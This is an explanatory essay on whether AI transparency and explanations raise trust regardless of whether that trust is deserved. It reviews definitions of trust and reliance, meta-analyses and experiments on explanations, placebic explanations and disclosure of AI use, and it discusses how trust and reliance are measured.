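# Does the appearance of transparency increase trust in AI whether or not the trust is deserved?

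## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

Many AI systems show users something about how they reached an output. A classifier may highlight the features that contributed to its label, a chatbot may list sources, and some language models display part of the text they generate before answering. Researchers and developers have often expected this transparency to make people trust AI more. A more troubling claim is that the appearance of transparency is enough to increase trust, whether or not the system deserves it. Experiments have produced evidence for and against this, partly because researchers have tested several different claims under the same name and used measures of trust that may not agree.

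Suppose a program for sorting wildlife photographs labels a picture of a raccoon "cat" and gives the justification that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. The user sees all three in the picture and accepts the label. The justification is true, but raccoons have these features too, so looking for them could not reveal the mistake, even if it felt like checking the label.

The list of features comes from *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), which used a cat with fur, whiskers and claws to illustrate what DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted from future systems. They would give reasons for a label instead of a probability. DARPA launched the programme in May 2017 to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, which includes knowing when a system will fail, rather than to increase trust.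 The justification in the raccoon case has the same form as DARPA's example, but it doesn't help the user notice a failure.

### Terms

Transparency is information that users receive about how a system works or why it gave a particular output. Perceived transparency is how open and understandable the system feels to them, regardless of what it reveals. The user with the raccoon learned almost nothing about the program but may still have found it very clear.

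An explanation is any material that a system presents as the reason for an output, such as highlighted features, a written justification or a reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes before its answer. Users may see all of a reasoning trace, a summary of it or none of it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if users find it convincing. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information, such as "the answer is B because B fits best".

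*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a definition of trust that is still among the most cited. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's advice or shifting one's own judgement towards it. Lee and See connect the two with a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions, and intentions lead to actions only as far as circumstances allow.

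In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy people perceive it to be, and point out that either can exist without the other. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot build in trust, because people form it from whatever cues they have. Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because trust requires a partner capable of good will. Everett and colleagues treat that question as separate from how people behave, and the evidence they review suggests that people do treat AI systems as things they can trust.

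Appropriate trust matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See divided this match into three properties. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Trust above that level is overtrust, and they cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust below that level is distrust, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone whose trust rises only from six to seven out of ten while a system's accuracy rises from 50 to 95% has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments, or only to the machine as a whole over the long run.

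When an adviser answers one question at a time, specificity means deciding whether to trust each answer. Discernment measures how well a user does this. It is the share of right advice the user accepts minus the share of wrong advice the user accepts. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. If 70% of a system's answers are right and a user accepts 70% of the answers at random, the user has the right level of trust overall but no discernment.

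Lee and See told designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Their recommendations included a form of transparency, which was to show a machine's intermediate results in a way that operators can follow. But their review also reported that trust often depended on surface features with no obvious link to what a system could do. In one study, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

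### Four versions of the claim

"Transparency increases trust whether or not the trust is deserved" can mean at least four things.

- (a) Transparency raises trust on average.
- (b) Transparency also raises acceptance of wrong advice.
- (c) Transparency raises acceptance of wrong advice as much as acceptance of right advice, so discernment does not improve.
- (d) Transparency raises trust even when the explanation is empty or false.

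The easiest part of the claim to test is whether trust rises on average. Researchers give one group an explanation, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare how much the two groups trust the system. Meta-analysts can then pool the results of many such experiments. However, a rise in trust doesn't show that the trust is undeserved. If the paper-mill operators had come to trust good controllers after seeing how they worked, the extra trust would have been deserved.

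To find out whether people accept more wrong advice, an experimenter has to know which advice is wrong and include enough of it. Even then, a rise in overreliance doesn't settle whether transparency increases trust regardless of whether the trust is deserved. If explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers from 40 to 45% and acceptance of right answers from 60 to 90%, users would follow more mistakes than before. But their discernment, measured as the gap between the two rates, would more than double, from 20 points to 45, so reporting only the rise in overreliance would be accurate but misleading.

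That is why version (c) compares the two increases. It is also hard to establish, because it is a claim that the two are equal. A small experiment may find no significant difference between the increases only because it was too small to detect one, so the range of differences consistent with the data matters more than whether the result was significant.

Testing the version of the claim about empty or false explanations requires another group of participants, who see something that looks like an explanation but is not one. Without that group, researchers cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of its appearance. The evaluation plan that Gunning and Aha describe had four conditions: a system with its explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a standard system that cannot explain itself. None of these showed users an empty or false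 explanation. The test is harder for language models because experimenters would have to establish whether a reasoning trace is faithful before they could call it false.

Some of these versions can be true while others are false. After a placebic explanation, people might report more trust in a system on a questionnaire but follow no more of its mistakes when they have to choose an answer.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

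Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI). Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with the help of machine predictions. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the prediction, and found that heatmaps and examples raised it. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions through different interfaces. Revealing how the algorithm worked improved comprehension but did not change trust, as measured by a survey scale. Both results could be right, even though they seem to conflict as findings about transparency and trust, because the first concerns behaviour and the second an attitude, and the tasks were different.

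Trust, an attitude, can differ from reliance, a behaviour, because reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task. A clerk with two hundred files to clear may follow advice that she does not much trust, and a specialist may ignore a tool that he rates highly because he trusts himself more. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it, but has no time to switch it on.

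People can report more trust without relying more on a system, or less trust without relying less. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In a cross-cultural preprint, Everett and colleagues report that people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. A study that used only a questionnaire or only a behavioural measure would have missed this mismatch.

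Many trust questionnaires also mix direct questions about trust with questions about the system's qualities, such as whether ChatGPT is reliable. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can or should fully separate the two. The mixture still complicates research on transparency, because an explanation might change what people believe about a system's competence without changing their willingness to depend on it. A single rating of the whole system also can't show whether someone trusts it on some questions but not others, which is what matters most here.

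### What each measure can hide

Behavioural measures also have faults. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen a measure of overreliance, eight a measure of underreliance, and eight how often people agreed with the system. Raees and Papangelis found no settled set of measures, and they warn that neither accuracy nor agreement alone shows whether people relied on the right advice.

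An invented example shows why. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, he accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. When he rejects an answer, he gives the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer produces a correct decision. The last two columns of the table show the results for a system that gets only 30 answers right, with the user's acceptance rates unchanged.

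| | 70 right, no explanations | 70 right, explanations | 30 right, no explanations | 30 right, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 49 of 70 | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Agreement rate | 64% | 84% | 56% | 76% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 23.4% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
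| Decision accuracy | 64% | 72% | 56% | 48% |

The agreement rate rises by 20 points with both the good system and the bad one. A trust rating might well do the same, and neither figure measures whether the answers were right.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong is a poor measure of overreliance. With the better system, it rises only from 23.4 to 25.0% when the user goes from following half of the system's mistakes to following 70% of them, because the user also accepts more right answers. It then rises to 62.5% in the third column, where the user's behavior is unchanged and only the system is worse. To measure overreliance, one has to divide the number of wrong answers the user accepted by the number of wrong answers the system gave, not by the total number accepted.

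With the better system, the explanations raise decision accuracy, the measure an employer would care about, from 64 to 72%. The user's discernment, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, does not change. Accuracy rises because he agrees more often with a system that is usually right. With the worse system, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy from 56 to 48%.

A line of algebra gives the general rule. Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the user accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

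accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

If explanations raise both *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by *d* × (2*p* − 1). Accuracy therefore rises when the system is right more than half the time, falls when the system is right less than half the time, and stays the same at exactly half. In an experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy equals one half plus half the discernment, so it measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment with a mostly accurate system, accuracy also rises when people simply agree more often. A user who accepted everything from the better system would score 70%, almost as much as the user with explanations.

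Better decisions therefore do not prove that trust is better calibrated. A hospital that knows its system is right 70% of the time, and expects that to continue, still has reason to welcome eight more correct decisions in every hundred. Problems arise when the system is used on cases for which it is less reliable and users keep agreeing with it.

Discernment also has a weakness, because the result can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. Measured in odds, the user in the example improves. Without explanations, the odds of accepting a right answer are 2.3 times the odds of accepting a wrong one, and with explanations they are 3.9 times. Two researchers could look at the same answers and disagree about whether explanations helped this user tell right answers from wrong ones, although the user's accuracy with the worse system falls whichever measure they choose.

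These measures also can't distinguish a user who followed the system's advice from one who reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore ask participants to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. For estimates such as prices, they can compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the system's. For choices with one right answer, Raees and Papangelis describe a pair of measures that ten of their 22 studies drew on. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the system's answer when they began wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they began right and the system was wrong. Both leave out cases in which the person and the system made the same mistake. Older measures count those cases as overreliance if the person keeps the wrong answer, even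 though the advice may not have influenced them.

### How much people rely, and how well they choose

Researchers can carefully count right and wrong advice and still draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that in many studies, people working with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests that they should have followed the system more. But when researchers sort the errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting the system's wrong advice, which suggests that people followed it too much.

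The contradiction comes from defining good reliance as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody can do that reliably without already knowing the answers. A person who follows advice that has a 90% chance of being right has decided well, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The definition also counts all errors equally, whether the person's own judgement on that case was nearly as good as the system's or far better.

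Guo and colleagues replace it with two separate quantities. The reliance level is the probability that a person's final answer is the system's, counting only cases in which the person and the system disagreed at first. It records how much someone relies and nothing about whether the choices were good. To judge the choices, the framework compares the person's average score, *B*, with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve under three sets of rules:

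- the baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always following the system or always following the person's own first answer, whichever is better;
- the benchmark, *R*, is the score from choosing between the two case by case, with perfect use of all the information available;
- the constrained benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the score from following the system exactly as often as the real person did, but on the best possible selection of cases.

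The difference between *R* and *R*₀ is the most that combining human and machine could add in that experiment. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

In an invented example, the baseline scores 70, the benchmark 90, the constrained benchmark 88 and the person 75. Reliance loss is (90 − 88)/(90 − 70), or 10%, and discrimination loss is (88 − 75)/(90 − 70), or 65%. Changing how much the person trusts the system could recover at most 2 points, and recovering the other 13 depends on the person learning which answers to follow.

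A similar pattern appeared when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had given people AI advice on law-school admission test questions, with and without explanations. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve decisions because people over-relied on the system. In the reanalysis, people did follow the system more often than was ideal in every condition, but this made their decisions only slightly worse. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, because people followed the system on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from over-reliance or the discrimination loss. The main analysis may overstate the discrimination loss, because it compares people with an ideal decision-maker who is treated as able to foresee the observed outcomes, a standard no real person could reach. Guo and colleagues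 report that a coarser, more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions.

They also returned to Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the system was so much better than the participants that always following it was nearly the best possible policy. Agreeing with it more often would almost certainly improve decisions, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people can improve on the system's advice. Heatmaps and a plain statement of the system's accuracy led to similar reliance loss, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement of accuracy.

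Under the framework, an ideal decision-maker who already has the case, the advice and a first judgement gains nothing from an explanation that merely reworks the case and the advice. Such an explanation can help only because real people overlook things, and it succeeds if it draws their attention to whatever separates a good answer from a bad one. Pointing out a ringed tail would do that, but pointing out fur, whiskers and claws does not. A citation that adds facts the user did not have could help even an ideal decision-maker.

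To measure reliance in this way, researchers need each participant's own answer before the advice arrives, but people who have committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it at once. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a multi-step procedure and 20 relied on novices. Nearly all the measures also assume that a task has one correct answer and that a person either accepts or rejects the advice. This assumption fits labeling a photograph better than it fits reading a page of text from a language model, because a reader may accept some sentences, doubt others and rewrite others.

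## Does transparency usually raise trust at all?

Transparency usually raises trust, but only slightly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found that people tend to trust AI systems a little more when they are more explainable. In some experiments, though, transparency lowered trust or left it unchanged. An average over many studies also doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

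### An average of 90 studies

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers published between 2017 and 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust". They kept 90 of the 1,305 records they found. They excluded studies that did not report the statistics they needed, such as sample sizes and correlation coefficients, or that used statistical methods they considered incorrect. They focused on non-generative AI, such as decision trees and predictive neural networks, rather than chatbots.

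The pooled correlation was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of 0.196 is about 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. If every study had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, a person picked at random from the group with explanations would trust the system more than a person picked from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but on the scale they cite, moderate correlations start at 0.3.

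The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and the individual studies differed a lot. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.37. Explainability is then associated with noticeably more trust in some settings and hardly any more in others.

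Even this weak average correlation may not mean that explanations raise trust. Atf and Lewis don't give separate results for experiments that assigned explanations at random and surveys in which people rated both a system's explainability and their trust in it. In a survey, people who like a system may rate it highly on both, which would produce a correlation even if explanations had no effect on trust. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the average mostly reflects attitudes, which can differ from behaviour. The other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these yielded correlation coefficients.

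Atf and Lewis found little sign that journals had published only positive results, because the studies' results were spread evenly around the average. But the way they selected studies could still have favored positive results. A researcher who finds no relationship may mention it without reporting the coefficient, and such a study would not have been among the 90.

### Why a positive average can't show that trust was deserved

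The pooled correlation does not account for how often the systems were right. It could be the same even if explanations raised trust equally in a system that is right 95% of the time and in one that is right 55% of the time.

Good transparency might not raise average trust. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who argue that models people can interpret may create distrust as well as trust, and that their value lies in letting users decide whether to trust them. If a user correctly believes that half of the systems she might encounter are reliable, an explanation that revealed which kind she had would raise her trust in the reliable systems and lower it by the same amount in the unreliable ones, so her average trust across all the systems would not change.

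If trust rises across many systems, something else must therefore explain the rise. Users may have started out too distrustful, and transparency corrected this. Researchers may have chosen systems that were better than users expected. Or, as critics worry, the explanations may have persuaded people of more than they revealed. Any of the three could produce the same pooled correlation.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

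If explanations helped people judge when to trust a system, their decisions should improve. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments that could show such an improvement. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all using tasks in which people choose between given options and each choice can be marked right or wrong. Its comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations include 7,706 participants.

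Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores between people.

| Comparison | Pooled difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained and unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained and unexplained advice, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
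| Explained and unexplained advice, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Explained and unexplained advice, high-risk studies removed | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

People who received advice with explanations did much better than people who worked alone, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the advice. Adding explanations made little difference. If participants' scores in an experiment typically varied by 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 would mean less than one extra correct decision in a hundred.

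Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated the studies' risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers things like how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported their results selectively. The reported gain from explanations rose with the risk of bias, from 0.05 in low-risk studies to 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the figure of 0.28 is not very reliable, but without those four the overall gain is no longer statistically significant.

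The kind of explanation mattered little. The estimated gain was 0.11 for highlighting the features behind an output, 0.07 for showing similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the system to give a different output. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The results were also more uniform than those on trust. When Haag removed five unusual estimates, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average gain was still only 0.10.

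Haag measured accuracy rather than trust, but the small gain in accuracy limits how much explanations can have changed people's behaviour. By the earlier formula, if a system is right 75% of the time and people accept 10 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers, their accuracy rises by five points. A one-point gain would mean they accepted only two points more. A large, indiscriminate rise in reliance should therefore have produced larger gains than Haag found, except in experiments where the system was wrong about half the time.

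Atf and Lewis's correlation would be a difference of roughly 0.4 on Haag's scale if it came from comparisons between two equal groups. Explanations may make people feel better about AI without making them decide much better, but the two meta-analyses pool different studies, so they can't show that both things were true of the same people. Haag could not analyse trust with the data available.

### When more information does not mean more trust

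In *Transparency and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner (2020) found that transparency lowered trust, the opposite of what developers usually hope for. Participants in their experiment classified texts with the help of a machine-learning tool, and the researchers varied how much information the tool gave them.

A fall in trust isn't necessarily a failure, since users who notice that a tool has given weight to irrelevant words have good reason to trust it less. But if the display merely leads them to reject good advice, they use the tool less well. A fall in reliance also does not prove that users learned anything true, because bogus explanations have reduced reliance too.

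*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) found that the effect of transparency on trust depended on whether people had got the result they expected. The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The students were upset but calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. They were upset again when he published the original and corrected grades side by side.

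Kizilcec recreated these stages in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or careless graders. After grading their own essays, 103 learners received their adjusted grades with one of three amounts of information, assigned at random. One group saw a single sentence giving the grade. Another also read that the system had adjusted it for the graders' bias and accuracy, using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". The third group read the same explanation and also saw their peers' individual grades and how the system had adjusted them.

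Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given themselves.

| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
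|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation of the method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did. Adding the explanation removed this difference, but adding the individual grades brought it back. Averaged over all learners, transparency had no significant effect on trust, so a researcher who had not recorded the grades learners expected would have concluded that it made no difference.

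Kizilcec concludes that designers should offer neither too little information nor too much. But the fullest version added a different kind of information, because it showed learners the outcomes as well as the method. He suggests that the extra figures may have drawn people's attention back to a grade they thought unfair, or confused them, since people reported understanding the system better when they saw only the explanation.

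A less comfortable reading of the same figures is that disappointed learners trusted the system most when they received a reassuring explanation of its method and nothing to check it against. Few learners could have checked whether an expectation maximization algorithm had treated them fairly, whereas anyone could compare a list of grades. They may still have been right to trust the system. An earlier study of peer grading, by Kulkarni and colleagues, found that 66% of median peer grades came within 10% of an instructor's grade, so some complaints in a course like this would be justified and others not. Kizilcec did not have instructors regrade the essays, so he could not say which learners had good reason to be disappointed.

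The experiment was also small, with 103 people divided among six combinations of information and expectation. Expectations were not assigned at random, so learners who overrated their essays may have differed from the rest in other ways. One of the four questions in the trust score was about understanding, so the score partly measured whether the system felt transparent.

### Explanations after a disappointment

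Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, dealt with one of these problems by controlling what people expected. According to *To explain or not?*, Penn State's news release about the experiment, 227 single people in the United States answered questions about themselves on smartmatch.com, a dating site the researchers had invented. The site told them it normally produced five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed them two, five or ten. Participants also received a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none, which made nine conditions of about 25 people each.

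According to the paper's abstract, detailed explanations raised trust and the feeling of understanding the system when the site produced more or fewer matches than the five it had promised. Concise explanations worked better when it produced exactly five. In the news release's somewhat different account, people who got five matches trusted the site without any explanation, and a simple explanation was enough for those who got ten. The abstract is the more reliable source, but in both accounts people who got only two matches responded best to a detailed explanation.

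This is compatible with Kizilcec's finding that disappointed learners lost trust when they saw the most detail, because the extra detail in his experiment was a set of disappointing grades, whereas Sun and colleagues gave people more detail about the algorithm. In both experiments, explaining how the system worked raised trust among people who had just received less than they hoped for. If that pattern holds more widely, explanations may raise trust most when users have begun to doubt a system. An explanation ought to clear up doubt that comes from a misunderstanding, but when the system really has failed, an explanation could lead users to drop a sensible suspicion.

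Neither experiment can show how often each of these happens. On the dating site, performance meant the number of matches, not whether any would have led to a good date, so there was no record of success or failure to judge people's trust against.

### Opposing effects in the same person

Information about an AI system can also give someone reasons both to trust it and to dislike it. Yu and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees' Trust*, asked people in China with work experience to imagine working in a team at a car company where an AI system assigned the tasks. Some read only the system's decision, while others also read about its reasons and how it had reached the decision. Yu and Li kept the answers of 235 people, although the group sizes they report add up to 225.

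The fuller description raised average ratings of perceived transparency from 4.47 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. People who found the system more transparent also thought it more effective, which was associated with more trust, but they felt more uncomfortable with its decisions, which was associated with less trust. Yu and Li suggest that people may feel threatened when a machine becomes easier to understand and so seems more human. They think these opposing effects partly explain why studies of transparency and trust have reached such different results.

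Their own figures give discomfort only a minor part. To find how much each path contributes to trust, one multiplies the estimated effects of its steps. The results are in points on the seven-point scale:

- through perceived transparency and effectiveness: 0.544 × 0.277 × 0.734 = 0.111;
- through perceived transparency and discomfort: 0.544 × 0.184 × (−0.146) = −0.015;
- through perceived transparency alone: 0.544 × 0.203 = 0.110.

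The gain in trust through effectiveness is more than seven times the loss through discomfort. Together, the three paths should have raised trust by about 0.21 points, but the groups differed by only 0.086, with an interval from −0.229 to 0.401. Most of the shortfall comes from a remaining effect of −0.119 that is unrelated to the feelings Yu and Li measured and may be due to chance.

These feelings also may not have caused the changes in trust, because participants rated everything in the same questionnaire and only the description of the system varied at random. The scales also overlap. One of the three trust questions asked whether people would feel comfortable relying on the system, which is close to asking about discomfort. The experiment does show that a system can seem clearly more transparent to people without increasing their trust, or without increasing it enough for a study of this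 size to detect.

### Telling people that AI was used

People also use "transparency" to mean disclosing that AI was involved in some work, which is different from explaining how the AI works. A student who learns that a professor used AI to grade her essay still doesn't know how the system chose the grade. Kizilcec's experiment, by contrast, gave participants information about how the grading system worked.

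In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across thirteen experiments that people trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI. The people who lost trust by disclosing included professors, analysts and supervisors. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to a sense that using AI for the work was not quite legitimate. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

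These results show a loss of trust in the person who used the AI, not in the AI system. Someone may think less of a professor for using AI to grade and still expect the system to grade accurately. The results therefore don't contradict the small positive average that Atf and Lewis found. A company that labels AI-written messages and explains how its system works could reduce customers' trust in its staff while increasing their trust in the system.

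### What decides the direction

Whether an explanation raises or lowers trust seems to depend mainly on how it compares with the user's expectations. A careful description of the grading method may reassure someone who suspects that a grade is arbitrary, while someone who assumed that a tool understood the texts it classified may be disappointed to learn that it counts words. People who get the result they expected have less reason to look closely at an explanation, and Kizilcec uses this to explain why there was no effect among learners who were content with their grades.

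The content of an explanation also affects trust. Explaining a fair procedure gives people a reason to accept a result they dislike, while showing them the figures behind the result lets them dispute it. A developer can therefore raise or lower trust by choosing which to show, without changing the system. In Kizilcec's study, the same algorithm graded all the learners, but average trust among those who were disappointed ranged from 2.77 to 3.72 depending on what they saw.

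People sometimes trust a system for reasons unrelated to how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Cech and Wagner worked with residents of Aspern Seestadt, a district of Vienna, on a digital tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the data, the calculations and their limits, but it did little to change their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

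## Do explanations that say nothing raise trust?

Empty explanations have raised trust in some experiments, but the evidence is limited, and other experiments found no change. The idea that they might work comes from a psychology experiment at a photocopier, which didn't involve AI and whose results later writers have often exaggerated.

### The copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied whether people pay attention to the reasons others give them. An experimenter approached 120 people at a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The request counted as a small favour if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and a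 large one if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a large favour it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they thought that people agree out of habit when a small request comes with a reason, and consider the content of the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. The evidence for the second part is weaker, because the real reason's advantage for large favours was not statistically significant.

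The percentages also look more decisive than they are, because 60% was only nine people and 93% was fourteen. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19 points. The true difference could therefore be anything from zero to about 70 points. For small and large favours together, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty one and 62.5% when given the real one. So the popular lesson that any reason works as well as a good one doesn't fit the original results.

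Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran two studies at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, and did not reproduce the result. In another study, fewer people agreed when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Gelman points out that Folkes did not repeat the original experiment exactly. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

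Letting a stranger use a copier doesn't require much trust either. Someone could notice that the reason was empty and still agree out of politeness.

### A nutrition app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty reasons also work when they come from software. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Salad was her least favorite food, but the app recommended one for lunch, with two other dishes as alternatives.

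Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read that the algorithm used the details to calculate how many calories and nutrients the mother needed, and they also saw how certain the system was. But the app was a mock-up with no algorithm, so the calculations described to the last group never took place. The experiment therefore compared empty explanations with ones that only seemed more informative.

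| People out of ten who | No explanation | Empty explanation | "Real" explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| believed the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All ten people who got no explanation rejected the salad because the mother disliked it. The four who chose it after an empty explanation said they wanted the best result for her and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. This does not count as overreliance, because Eiband and colleagues deliberately left it unclear whether the salad was the right choice.

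With ten people in each group, these results are only suggestive. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests, and all the participants had a background in IT. If empty explanations had no effect on what people chose, a gap as large as four against none would turn up by chance about 9% of the time.

The explanation for the salad was not quite empty either. It said that people would get the best result with the recommended dish "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That is a poor reason, but the explanation also included a promise of the best result, which three of the people who turned the salad down mentioned when they explained their choice. Some of the effect may have come from this promise rather than from the appearance of a reason.

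### What a placebo control isolates

Eiband and colleagues recommended that other researchers compare explanations with empty ones, and not only with no explanation. People who see an explanation have more to read than people who see none, and may get the impression that the developers took the trouble to justify the system. A placebo group gets the extra text and the impression without the information, which makes it possible to split the effect in two:

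real − none = (empty − none) + (real − empty).

An explanation can raise trust because it looks like a reason or because of what it says. In the nutrition app, eight more people trusted the algorithm with the "real" explanation than with none. In the placebo group, which saw an empty explanation, the increase was seven, which leaves one for the content. Without that group, a researcher would have attributed all eight to the information.

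The split's accuracy depends on how closely the placebo resembles the real explanation. If the real explanation includes a chart and the empty one is a single sentence, the second bracket also contains the effect of the chart's appearance. A placebo explanation also can't measure what people expect from AI in general, because they have those expectations with or without an explanation. Measuring them requires a sham system. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even after the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

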